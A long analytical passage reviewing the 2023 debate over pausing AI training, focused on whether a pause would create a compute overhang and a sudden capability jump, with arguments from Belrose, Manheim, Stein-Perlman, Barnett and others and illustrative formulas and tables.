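Belrose accepted that the size of the overhang depends on how fast the pause ends, and that an ideal policy would phase it out over a fairly long time. She did not think this could fully solve the problem, because the hardware that laboratories could legally use for training would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause.

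Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose that chips improve at a constant rate, that a pause holds training compute still for P years, and that regulators then let it catch up over R years. During those R years the permitted compute has to cover P + R years of improvement, so its number of doublings per year exceeds the normal number by a factor of

(P + R) / R = 1 + P/R

After a ten-year pause, a five-year phase-out would make the compute available on a fixed budget grow three times as fast as normal, doubling every ten months instead of every thirty. With a twenty-year phase-out, it would grow 1.5 times as fast. A long enough phase-out would bring growth close to the normal rate, but never all the way down to it. Regulators could also let training compute grow at the normal rate from where it stopped, but they would then have to hold it permanently below what laboratories could afford.

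Growth at these rates would not be a sudden jump. Frontier training compute has doubled about every five months since 2020, which is faster than doubling every ten months, although rising budgets would again add to the growth after a pause. Belrose's argument that a pause would be dangerous therefore depends mainly on her doubt that governments would carry out a careful phase-out at all.

Her reasons for that doubt were political. She assumed that the pause would cover one or more Western countries while AI kept improving somewhat more slowly elsewhere. Training hardware would become cheaper and smaller, so the pause would be harder to enforce every year. The debate over when to lift it would become a culture war with little connection to the state of safety research, and the pausing countries would quarrel over it. As other countries caught up, pressure would grow to end the pause as soon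 as possible, which would make a gradual end difficult.

Belrose also expected a pause to cause harms that did not depend on a sudden jump in capabilities. Illegal laboratories would rent hardware abroad, and the least cautious researchers would go to work for companies in countries without a pause. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes, such as models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. Safety researchers might need government approval for their work. She admitted that some of these predictions were probably wrong, but thought them plausible given how governments had behaved.

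Gideon Futerman, another commenter, thought each of Belrose's forecasts might be plausible but doubted that so many could come true together, because they belonged to different scenarios. If governments saw AI as ordinary enough to leave chip research alone and let companies move abroad, he argued, they would be unlikely to risk war over a breach of the pause. If they saw it as a threat worth a war, they would first put heavy economic and diplomatic pressure on countries that refused to join.

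Belrose's overhang argument has a similar problem. She predicted that rivals catching up would set a deadline for the pause, so it might last only as long as the lead of the countries that adopted it, but it would have to last ten years to produce the factor of 16. Stein-Perlman said that nobody knew how long China would need to catch up if the United States, Britain and Europe paused, and considered this one of the most important unknowns. Laboratories in other countries would be using the new chips during the pause. When it ended, Western laboratories might leap forward, but partly to a level that others had already reached gradually. The jump for the world as a whole would be largest after a long, global pause, which Belrose thought highly unlikely.

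Manheim, who wanted lasting international regulation, called the temporary pause by a few countries a straw man. Belrose replied that advocates could not assume a first step would lead to a global agreement, and that much of the debate was about what would happen if it failed. She also wrote that unless governments implemented a pause perfectly, the resulting overhang would probably add more catastrophic risk than the extra alignment research removed, but she did not estimate either effect.

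### Where overhang ranked among the harms

Readers had trouble telling how much of Belrose's opposition depended on overhang. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that she was offering several reasons, each sufficient on its own. Belrose confirmed this, agreed that she could have been clearer, and later added a note at the top of the essay saying that her opposition was "disjunctive". Refuting the overhang argument alone would not have changed her mind, because she also thought the world was unlikely ever to establish a global pause that achieved its advocates' goals. Even if it did, she thought the pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much.

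In the essay, Belrose had mentioned tyranny only briefly and referred readers to other contributions, including Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). On 21 September, in an exchange with Manheim, she put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30–40% if efforts to impose a global pause worked. She put the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. In assessing an enforced global pause, she ranked the risk of tyranny first, the added risk of a fast takeoff second, and the possibility that the pause would produce some useful alignment research third.

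By these probabilities, tyranny is a much larger risk than misalignment. If nearly all of a 2% misalignment risk comes from fast takeoffs, a pause that doubled this risk would add about two percentage points, compared with thirty or more from tyranny. An overhang would have to multiply the risk of a fast takeoff about sixteenfold to add thirty points.

Belrose's 30–40% estimate for tyranny depends heavily on what enforcement involves, and she did not say how she arrived at it. Manheim asked whether she meant a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections by several countries. She answered that she gave some probability to the ordinary treaty but thought global governance would very likely be necessary. Under the pause she considered more realistic, limited to a few countries, the danger of a world government mostly disappears. The remaining harms include overhang,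 illegal laboratories, lost leads and hostile rivals, which she did not rank.

Belrose thought misalignment was unlikely, and said this made the expected benefits of a pause smaller, so its side effects should count for more. Stein-Perlman answered that the same optimism shrinks the harm a pause could do to alignment. Such optimism counts against a pause mainly if alignment is likely to succeed with smooth progress and much less likely to succeed without it. That was close to Belrose's position, since she placed nearly all the danger in fast takeoffs. Her overhang argument therefore depends on both the judgement that a jump would be far more dangerous than steady progress and the judgement that a pause would make a jump considerably more likely.

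Belrose was less opposed to slowing AI without stopping it. On 17 September she called a general slowdown "a more reasonable position that's a bit harder to argue against" than a moratorium. She thought overhang was still a concern there, "but in a less acute manner". If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the rate she used, it grows sixteenfold in ten years, and a full stop leaves a sixteenfold gap. If regulators instead let training compute double every five years, it grows fourfold over the same period, and the gap is only fourfold. Laboratories would also keep building and testing stronger systems during a slowdown, which would maintain the feedback loop she described.

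Belrose supported some regulation. She favoured rules that apply when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model, and Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable for harm connected with a runaway takeoff. She did not object in principle to the United States trying to slow other countries' progress.

In October she republished the essay, lightly revised, on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's blog as *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*. Commenters on the forum had challenged her account of earlier alignment research, and she softened parts of it. She did not change the passage on hardware overhang or its figures.

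## The reply that no serious proposal ends all at once

Belrose's 16-fold and 256-fold jumps occur only if governments lift a pause all at once. During the debate week, several people replied that nobody serious was proposing that. They wanted restrictions to last until somebody could show that stronger systems were safe, and then to loosen gradually. If governments could be relied on to do this, the objection would lose its second premise, that the pause ends quickly, however much chips had improved during it.

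### Manheim's alternative to a temporary pause

David Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, began by rejecting the kind of pause the open letter had asked for. He wrote that nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, let alone enforce one, and that a halt by a single company or country would lack credibility and favour the least responsible developers. He knew of no concrete proposal, temporary or permanent, that he could support. He thought a voluntary six-month halt might send a useful signal, but suspected that laboratories would carry on as before and release their models slightly later.

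Manheim wanted governments to build up oversight first. They would make developers register the training of any system larger than GPT-3, along with its data and expected capabilities. They would also clarify which models they could already ban under existing law, and set a timetable for an international moratorium. In the meantime, every country would pass a law, effective in 2025, banning anyone from training or deploying a system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to refuse had reviewed it.

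The moratorium would have no set end date, but it would not be permanent. Each ban would cover one type of dangerous model and would last until safety experts broadly agreed that developers could build that type safely. Regulators would then relax the rules for that type alone, so the bans would not all end at once.

Ending a pause in stages rules out one big jump in capabilities, though perhaps not smaller ones. If regulators decide after eight years that a certain kind of model is safe, and their approval doesn't limit the size of the training run, developers can immediately build that kind of model using chips with eight years of improvements. Manheim left such details to negotiators. Lukas Gloor, who commented on the essay, suggested a "moving bright line", a limit on compute that would change over time and that laboratories could exceed if they had proved careful. Gloor doubted that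 a fixed limit would hold, because breaking it would get cheaper every year.

### The argument over the straw man

On 17 September, in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Manheim cited the other opening essays to argue that Belrose was attacking a straw man. He wrote that those essays described a stop-gap on the way to stronger international regulation, and he was especially annoyed because Belrose had been able to read them a week earlier.

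Belrose couldn't see how a stop-gap differed from a temporary pause. Manheim answered that none of the immediate steps he had listed was a pause. Belrose said that a period of preparation changed nothing, because advocates were very unlikely to win enough international backing and would either go ahead with too small a coalition or back down and have no pause.

On 19 September Manheim agreed with her that a fast takeoff would become more likely if the world stopped temporarily and then removed all limits, but he denied that anyone was advocating this. They still disagreed about how likely such a sudden end was.

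Manheim was mostly right about what people were advocating. According to *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter asking for one. Alexander thought the letter was a compromise that people had signed to support something else.

But Belrose was predicting what governments would do, and a government that wanted to act on the letter could have taken its six months literally. On 22 September Manheim himself wrote that Barnett had persuaded him a naive fixed-period pause was more plausible than he had thought. This concession considerably weakens the straw man charge, because governments can still adopt a policy that nobody recommends.

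### How the other proposals would end

Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, was not calling for a pause at that point either, and thought one would be useful only if governments used it to set up institutions that would keep reducing risk after it ended. These would include licensing, so that a regulator could reject individual projects, and emergency powers to temporarily shut down dangerous development. Under this plan, developers would still need a licence to use the accumulated hardware after the pause ended.

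Rob Bensinger, whose views were close to Yudkowsky's, wanted governments to enforce a global pause of several decades. He thought researchers needed that long to build up the field of alignment and develop less opaque kinds of AI. He also warned that better algorithms could make a compute threshold unsafe a few years after governments set it, and he wanted them to be able to ban systems of GPT-4's size later.

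Of the participants, Bensinger also came closest to the position that Manheim said nobody held. He thought a voluntary, temporary moratorium was obviously a good idea, though far from enough. Manheim objected with his own overhang argument. Laboratories that were confident of restarting in six months would keep building data centres, preparing data and finding improvements in small models, then combine all those improvements in the first large one. They would be less willing to invest if they faced a regulator who might never approve their next model. On this view, an open-ended restriction differs from a fixed pause even before it ends, because it discourages some of the investment that creates an overhang.

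Bensinger gave little weight to the danger of a jump. If smarter-than-human AI was three years away, he wrote, nobody would solve alignment in time whether progress was smooth or not. A two-year pause that gained only six months would still give governments six more months to step in. Manheim replied that this made sense only for someone almost certain of disaster. Someone less certain might reasonably prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of steady progress to a 10% chance after a two-year pause and a hurried 18 months. He also doubted that a short pause would lead to a longer one, because little new evidence of danger would appear during the pause to justify stronger rules, and governments would need years to respond when the jump came.

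Holly Elmore, who was organising protests against AI development, told Alexander in an email that he had taken the idea of a "mere pause" too much from its opponents. She said she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, perhaps until alignment research succeeded or effective regulation was in place. If alignment proved impossible, she said, the pause would at least keep people alive.

Greg Colbourn made the reply most bluntly, writing on 22 September that any serious pause would be indefinite and would end only when the world agreed that somebody had solved alignment well enough for humanity to survive. He thought many objections to a pause assumed a time limit, which he called unrealistic, and he asked when a treaty or moratorium had ever had a fixed expiry date.

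Many serious proposals have been set to end all at once. The nuclear arms agreements that Manheim cites as precedents for international restraint began with fixed terms. The limits on missile launchers agreed in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran for five years, and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) ran for fifteen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Expiry dates are therefore quite normal, although countries can agree to remove them.

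If a pause ends on a condition rather than a date, somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, raised this problem with pause advocates in questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026). He asked what measure an agreement between the United States and China would use, who would decide, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed about whether the condition had been met. If one country then resumed training at full scale, the other would have a strong reason to follow, and the pause could end abruptly without anyone having planned it.

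### A limit that falls over time

Colbourn wanted governments to regularly lower the legal limit on training compute to offset better algorithms while chip development was still unrestricted. Once reaching the limit became so cheap that governments could no longer enforce it, they would restrict hardware development too.

Lowering the limit keeps the pause tight, but it also makes a sudden end more dangerous. Under a fixed limit, developers can use better algorithms as they arrive, so models slowly improve during the pause and only the gains from larger training runs build up. Under a falling limit, the gains from algorithms build up too. If compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years and researchers halve the compute needed for a given result every two years, the jump in effective compute on a fixed budget after T years is

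fixed limit: 2^(T/2.5)

falling limit: 2^(T/2.5) × 2^(T/2)

| Length of pause | Jump if a fixed limit ends suddenly | Jump if a falling limit ends suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 times | 23 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 512 times |
| 20 years | 256 times | about 260,000 times |

The two-year rate for algorithms is illustrative. It is slower than most estimates for 2023, on the assumption that researchers make less progress when they cannot test ideas in large models. Even so, Colbourn's version protects people better than a fixed limit while it is in force, but leaves a far larger overhang if it fails.

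One way to avoid this is to stop the accumulation. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described such a pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023), a month after the debate. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would halt work on more capable AI, on building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and on algorithms that could contribute significantly. The halt would last until it was clear how to go forward. Little new hardware or algorithmic progress would build up for developers to use when the pause ended. Karnofsky presented this as an ideal and was less sure that a partial pause would be good.

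### How a long pause could end early

Belrose thought governments would adopt something much less complete and then end it in a hurry as countries outside the coalition caught up. Manheim replied on 20 September that how a treaty fails matters greatly. In his view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked, and the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which countries renounced war, had changed a great deal even though it had not prevented war. He could think of hardly any treaty that had made things worse, though he saw a stronger case that a weak treaty can get in the way of a better one.

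These precedents don't quite answer the overhang objection. Countries still have to build the prohibited weapons after an arms treaty lapses, whereas much of the hardware may already be running in data centres for other purposes when a limit on training compute lapses. Even if it had been useful for years, a failed compute treaty could therefore do harm in a way that a failed arms treaty usually does not.

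Zach Stein-Perlman described this kind of failure in an email that Alexander printed with *Pause For Thought*. Some people hoped that a pause would last until AGI. Developers would make the remaining progress through better algorithms or limited, permitted growth in compute, and would never exploit the overhang. But the United States might end the pause if it saw China catching up. Developers could then exploit the overhang at the worst moment, while the two countries were competing closely. Stein-Perlman favoured limits high enough to last, which would make a sudden reversal less likely, but he still called one a major risk.

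The size of that overhang would depend on how far behind China was. Alexander used two years as an example. At Belrose's rate, chips would improve over that time by a factor of 2^(2/2.5), or about 1.7, which is small by the standards of the field. Budgets and data centres could grow much faster. The main danger in this scenario is that a race would resume with a smaller lead. Unused chips would also make the race somewhat faster.

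Others doubted that a coalition would hold. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, expected every country to claim that it was complying while secretly breaking the rules. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that Manheim could not name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that the world had effectively banned in the last 150 years. Manheim suggested human cloning and CFCs, the industrial gases that damage the ozone layer, but conceded that neither was exactly what Monroe had in mind. Colbourn expected AGI to become taboo, as cloning had, which would make secret projects harder to staff and fund. Another commenter pointed to the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, noting that a country warns everyone else when it expels them.

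The policy writer Anton Leicht made the same prediction about second-best policy in 2026. He argued that the pause governments were likely to adopt would be unilateral, would leave out measures such as export controls, and would be worse than nothing. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* lists and disputes these claims. It also lists the small compute overhang among Leicht's reasons for thinking that AI was going well. On that view, a clumsy pause would create an overhang that the world had so far mostly avoided.

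### Barnett on why nobody would dare to lift it

Matthew Barnett worried instead that a pause might last too long. In his contribution to the debate week, on 19 September, he mostly left the drawbacks of a brief pause to others and asked what would happen if a pause continued indefinitely. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI in a way that delayed it by more than ten years, with no predictable end date.

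Barnett thought a short pause might become a long one, partly because the standard for ending it might be impossible to meet. If developers had to prove that a system was safe, and the main fear was an AI that hides its intentions, he doubted that they could do so in six months or even in decades. A short measure had already become a long one in Germany, where the government suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. But Barnett also listed several moratoriums that ended quickly, including the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts later looked at how permanent heavy regulation tends to be.

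Barnett's other reason was overhang. As in the spring, he argued that fear of a jump could lead governments to extend a pause again and again. In September he added that they might instead lift it very slowly, and that either outcome would have much the same effect as an indefinite ban, whatever the original intent.

The longer a pause lasted, the harder it would be to enforce. Barnett estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP, which he thought might eventually be enough to train human-level AI, cost about $1 million in 2023. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, the same computation would cost about $62,500 after ten years and $3,900 after twenty. Governments would at first have to watch a few large data centres, and later almost anybody with a decent computer. Barnett thought that only something like a global police state could keep this up for more than a few decades. Alexander summed up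 the choice as either a disastrous release of the overhang or ever harsher international pressure to prevent one.

Barnett's argument partly supports the people he was arguing against. Governments that fear a jump have a reason to lift a pause slowly, as Manheim and Colbourn wanted. His argument is also hard to reconcile with Belrose's expectation that pressure from rivals would end a pause hastily. The two forecasts can both come true only in different circumstances, or one after the other if governments extend a pause out of caution until a rival or cheap hardware forces them to give it up. That sequence would be the worst for overhang, since the sudden end would follow many years of accumulation. Barnett, though, thought most of the harm from a very long pause would come from oppressive enforcement and the lost benefits of AI.

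### Whether the bad outcomes fit together

Gideon Futerman objected that Belrose's forecasts belonged to different scenarios, drawing on the concept of "securitisation" from international relations. A government securitises an issue when it treats the issue as a threat to the state's existence, which then justifies measures that would otherwise be unacceptable. In Belrose's forecasts, governments securitised AI enough to risk war over it but not enough to restrict chips.

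Futerman expected one of two replies from Belrose. She might say that each outcome was plausible separately, in which case he thought she should sound less confident about the whole list. Or she might say that countries would see AI differently. He doubted that these differences would last, because ideas spread between countries and powerful states pressure weaker ones. If the United States or China treated the pause as vital to its security, countries under its influence would not get away with breaking it.

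His objection matters because a large overhang requires chips to keep improving freely during a pause that lasts many years. Governments worried enough to maintain a pause for a decade may well restrict hardware too, as Colbourn expected. If they are less worried, the pause will probably be short, leaving less time for better chips to accumulate.

However, the combination is less strange than Futerman made it sound. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national security grounds while paying companies to make more of them at home. A government that sees AI as a matter of survival may want better chips for that reason, and Futerman himself warned that treating AI as a security issue could encourage military development. Governments can also change their minds, so a pause might begin while AI seems fairly ordinary and end in a crisis ten years later.

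Suppose a long pause has a 1% chance of sudden collapse each year. It would have a 90% chance of lasting ten years and an 82% chance of lasting twenty. If it also loosened gradually, the overhang objection would have little force, because developers would probably never get to use the accumulated hardware all at once. If the yearly chance were 10%, the pause would more likely than not collapse within seven years, when chips would be seven times better at Belrose's rate, and a promise of gradual loosening would offer no protection. Belrose expected a pause with this higher risk of collapse, whereas Manheim and Colbourn had described a durable one that loosened gradually.

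## The reply that laboratories would not fully catch up

A pause that collapses causes a jump only if laboratories can quickly use what built up during it. On 14 September 2023, two days before the debate week opened, Zach Stein-Perlman examined that condition in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. He thought the usual claim, that slowing AI would create a compute overhang and so speed up progress later, was "far too strong". It clearly does not apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of research ideas. Even a cap on training compute, the policy most likely to create an overhang, does so only if somebody suddenly removes or evades the cap and progress then returns most of the way to where it would have been without it.

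### Full catch-up and plain resumption

Stein-Perlman used two simplified models, full catch-up and plain resumption, to describe what happens when a laboratory pauses bigger training runs and then resumes them. After a two-year pause, full catch-up would bring two years of progress at once, while plain resumption would cause no jump and leave later progress two years behind. He thought the truth was somewhere in between but didn't know where.

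A simple formula, which is only an illustration and not Stein-Perlman's own, covers the cases in between. Suppose the largest training runs normally grow by a factor of g each year and a pause lasts T years. Let k be the share of the missed growth that laboratories recover immediately, from 0 for plain resumption to 1 for full catch-up. Then

jump in training compute = g^(kT)

If runs grow fourfold each year, the jumps are:

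| Length of pause | k = 0 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | none | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 5 years | none | 5.7 times | 32 times | 1,024 times |

Halving k reduces the jump to its square root. This hardly matters for a six-month pause, since even full catch-up only doubles the compute. After a five-year pause, though, halving k turns a jump that nobody has come close to making into one that laboratories have made before. The formula probably overstates the jump after a long pause, because it keeps k the same however large the gap becomes, and a laboratory would presumably need longer to absorb a thousandfold increase than a twofold one.

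The time that laboratories do not recover is a lasting delay of (1 − k)T years. Stein-Perlman noted that the same uncertainty applies to whether a leading laboratory that pauses uses up its lead. If its rivals keep going, it permanently loses (1 − k)T years to them. Matthew Barnett had argued both that a pause would cause a jump and that OpenAI would lose its lead. Both could be partly true, but the more fully a laboratory catches up, the less of its lead it permanently loses.

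To get a sense of k, Stein-Perlman suggested asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. One could also compare a 10²⁸ FLOP run in 2023 with one of the same size a few years later. If the earlier model would be nearly as good, compute is most of what matters, and a laboratory could catch up by buying it. If it would be much worse, the laboratory also needs whatever researchers learn in the years between. He wanted a historical case in which something comparable to training compute grew steadily until an outside event interrupted it, but he doubted that a great one existed. A search for such cases followed in December.

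### Reasons to expect only partial catch-up

The simplest reason to doubt that laboratories would fully catch up is that developers learn from each training run how to do the next. Stein-Perlman expected a run of 10²⁸ FLOP to go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier, but couldn't say how much better. A laboratory coming out of a long pause would have skipped those intermediate runs.

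AI progress also helps to produce more of itself. Stein-Perlman listed several ways this happens:

- AI products earn revenue, which pays for larger runs.
- The promise of better systems attracts investment.
- Strong models help a laboratory to hire researchers and keep them.
- Chatbots generate data on language and on how people use them.
- AI tools speed up research.

A pause weakens all of these effects. Frightening capabilities might instead lead developers or governments to hold back, but Stein-Perlman thought that on balance AI progress speeds up further progress. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, he told Nora Belrose that these effects make takeoff faster than it would otherwise be, especially without a pause. He thought a pause would still make a fast takeoff worse, but by less than one would naively expect.

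The effect of revenue has since proved very large. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. If a pause had held developers at GPT-4's level from 2023, they could still have sold access to existing models, but it is hard to see how they would have raised that much money. Better chips would have been on the market when the pause ended, but developers would have had far less money to spend on them.

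AI tools are a weaker reason than they were in 2023 to expect that laboratories would only partly catch up. Researchers would keep their existing models during a pause on training new ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had been doubling about every month. Those agents could keep testing algorithms and preparing the next large run during a pause, so laboratories might now recover more of the lost progress than they could have in 2023.

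Stein-Perlman's third reason was that very large increases in run size may be inefficient. On 16 September he wondered why nobody had yet done a billion-dollar training run for a language model, and why developers had only recently passed $10 million. The price of compute didn't seem to explain it. He guessed that returns diminish sharply once a laboratory goes more than a couple of orders of magnitude beyond models that have been around for a while. Or perhaps laboratories had trouble getting enough chips to work in parallel, so a billion-dollar run would take years. In either case, laboratories could not fully use a large stock of cheap chips straight away.

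How much laboratories catch up also depends on what they have to stop. If they may train new models but not release them, they keep learning how to build stronger ones, and k should be closer to 1. Safety researchers could still benefit if laboratories shared the unreleased models with them. The public would have much less chance to adapt, since adapting mostly requires widespread use. Stein-Perlman thought alarming demonstrations might partly make up for the lack of such use.

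### An overhang in efficiency

One reader of Stein-Perlman's post thought a limit on compute could make the eventual jump larger. Researchers who expect twice as much compute next time look for ways to use it, but under a limit they would look for ways to get more out of what they have. Many of the tricks they found would work only in small models. A few might be fundamentally better methods that also worked in large ones, and laboratories could apply them at full scale once the limit ended. The reader called this unused potential an "efficiency overhang".

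The reader argued that laboratories were neglecting efficiency, citing their slow move to lower-precision arithmetic and their lack of interest in RWKV, a neural network design that needs less computation to run than the usual one. The reader thought that proposals for compute limits rarely considered this possibility, and weakly expected such limits to do more harm than good.

Stein-Perlman doubted that people whose job was scaling up training could easily switch to making substantial algorithmic progress, and he didn't think a shortage of money was holding algorithmic work back. He asked why laboratories hadn't already improved their methods faster if they could. Some improvements also appear only when researchers work with large models. To accept the reader's argument, he would have to believe both that searching for efficiency turns up methods that scale better and that laboratories weren't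 already searching. The reader conceded that researchers could not change direction overnight, so a limit would probably still gain a moderate amount of time.

Under the formula, a five-year pause with k = 0.5 ends in a 32-fold jump in compute. If researchers also found a method they would not otherwise have found, and it was four times as efficient at any size, the jump would be equivalent to a 128-fold increase in compute, the same as raising k from 0.5 to 0.7.

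Reasoning models later partly supported each side. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how researchers found better ways to use post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of data. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with the new methods, the earlier stage needed only a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance. Post-training had previously taken about a hundredth of the compute, so a gain that large suggests that the reader was right about neglected efficiency. But OpenAI could not immediately apply the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because this would have taken more experiments, data and time. A laboratory leaving a pause with methods it had tested only on small models would face the same difficulty, probably more severely.

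### Extra time now against time near the end

Even a pause that ends in a jump may be worth having, and Stein-Perlman would have accepted a small overhang to gain time. But he valued time most shortly before AI becomes very dangerous. Researchers then have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. There may also be new opportunities to act. Belrose gave time with powerful models more weight than Stein-Perlman did.

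Nick Laing, who described himself as a non-specialist, asked in the comments on Belrose's essay whether a worldwide halt to capabilities research wouldn't give humanity free extra time. Stein-Perlman agreed that free extra time is good, but said the reasonable version of the objection is that one should avoid gaining time in ways that reduce the time with more powerful systems. Jack Malde pointed out that a pause could be useful even if alignment research stalled along with everything else, because governments would have longer to work out standards and regulations. Chris Leong became more pessimistic about a pause after reading the essay, partly because it was unclear how much time it would add and how much "crunch time" it would take away.

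The formula gives a rough break-even point. A pause of T years provides T years with the models that exist when it starts, and the jump at the end skips kT years' worth of later progress. If a skipped year would have been worth v times as much to safety as a year of the pause, the pause comes out ahead when

T > v × kT, or v < 1/k

If laboratories catch up fully, a pause helps only if the skipped years are worth less than the years of the pause. With k = 0.5, the skipped years can be worth up to twice as much, the ratio Paul Christiano had used to discuss OpenAI's strategy, and with k = 0.25, up to four times as much.

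The value of v depends on when the pause starts and how far the jump reaches. A six-month pause in 2023 would have skipped at most the six months after GPT-4, when models were still far from the most dangerous level, so v would have been close to 1. A short pause just before dangerous AI would skip very valuable months, but the months of the pause would be valuable too, because researchers would spend them with nearly dangerous models. The worst case is a long pause that starts early and ends in a jump almost to the dangerous level, because researchers would gain years with weak models but lose the years when safety work matters most. Belrose's ten- and twenty-year examples are of this kind, unlike the six-month pause the letter proposed.

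### A high ceiling and a low one

Stein-Perlman agreed with Belrose that pauses with low ceilings are misguided, but concluded instead that "pauses should have a high ceiling". As an example, he supposed that, if nobody intervened, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would produce powerful AI in 2030. That size was a reasonable guess, because runs that grow fivefold each year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would reach about 1.6 × 10³⁰ in 2030.

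A ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would be 1/200 of GPT-4's training compute. Every leading laboratory would have to stop immediately, many organisations could afford to break the rule, and countries outside the agreement could soon take the lead. A ceiling of 10²⁸ FLOP would not affect anyone until about the start of 2027 on the same trend. Even then, few developers could reach it, and regulators would have far fewer sites to watch.

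Under the high ceiling, developers could still eventually reach powerful AI through better algorithms and more compute for running their models. Stein-Perlman told Belrose that a pause slightly below AGI could therefore last until AGI arrived, so the jump she feared when it ended would not occur.

He also suggested a limit that starts at about 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 and doubles every year. By 2030 it would have doubled seven times:

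10²⁶ × 2⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This version is close to the fixed high ceiling, but its limit starts to slow training in about 2025 and keeps rising afterwards. To see how long each version would have to hold, suppose that better methods, combined with using more compute to run models, make up for a threefold shortfall in training compute each year, or a twofold one on a more cautious assumption.

| Limit on a single run | Shortfall in 2030 | Powerful AI at a threefold gain each year | At a twofold gain |
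|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10²³ FLOP | 10 million times | about 2045 | about 2053 |
| Fixed at 10²⁸ FLOP | 100 times | about 2034 | about 2037 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, doubling yearly | 78 times | about 2032 | about 2033 |

These dates are only illustrative, and those for the low ceiling are probably too early, since researchers confined to tiny models would make less progress. Even so, the differences are large. Governments would have to enforce the low ceiling for more than twenty years while computation kept getting cheaper, and the high ceiling for roughly seven to ten years after it started to affect anyone. If each ceiling collapsed in 2030, full catch-up would mean a ten-million-fold jump from the low ceiling and a 100-fold jump from the high one. With k = 0.5, the jumps would be about 3,000-fold and 10-fold.

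The main difficulty is that nobody knows how much compute powerful AI needs. If it needs only 10²⁷ FLOP, a ceiling of 10²⁸ does nothing. Stein-Perlman preferred the doubling limit partly because it depends less on guessing the dangerous level correctly and stopping two or three orders of magnitude below it. The doubling limit would allow a 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 2027, roughly a year and a half later than the trend. In his AI Impacts post he also favoured a ceiling that rises gradually, or audits with safety tests, over a ceiling that simply ends.

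A high ceiling also leaves much hardware unused when powerful AI arrives. Developers could use it to run many copies of the new system, or to do a much larger training run if the rule then broke down. Another reader of the post estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and eight to run, and thought this mismatch was much of what people meant by overhang. Tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine but the compute needed to run it by only three, so the mismatch grows with model size. The reader suspected that it was already too large for further growth to matter much.

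Progress under the ceiling could also be quick. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Developers achieved those savings while also training larger models, which can help produce good small ones, so the savings might be smaller under a ceiling.

Gerald Monroe doubted that a limit on single training runs would have much effect, because a developer could train a few dozen specialised models, each just below 10²⁸ FLOP, and connect them in one data centre, as the human brain combines regions with different functions. Training 100 such models would bring the total to the 10³⁰ FLOP in Stein-Perlman's example. The developer might then train the models together on difficult tasks and automatically add new ones wherever the system performed badly.

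In reply, Greg Colbourn proposed allowing each developer perhaps one training run a year close to the limit, with complete financial audits to catch shell companies. At that rate, a developer would need a century to train 100 models. Another commenter later proposed having inspectors, or controls built into the chips, sample the training data several times a day. No one knows whether 100 linked models could match one trained with 100 times the compute. If they could, and no such rules existed, the limit would restrain developers much less than it appears to. But developers would probably add the models over time, so the pause would be weaker but would not necessarily end in a sudden jump in capabilities.

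### The guesses of 2023 and later training runs

The fourfold yearly growth in the first table fits the years after the debate fairly well. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run in its records is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a 24-fold increase in a little over two years, or slightly less than fourfold a year. The trend since 2020 is fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold growth, a five-year pause with full catch-up would end in a jump of about 3,100-fold.

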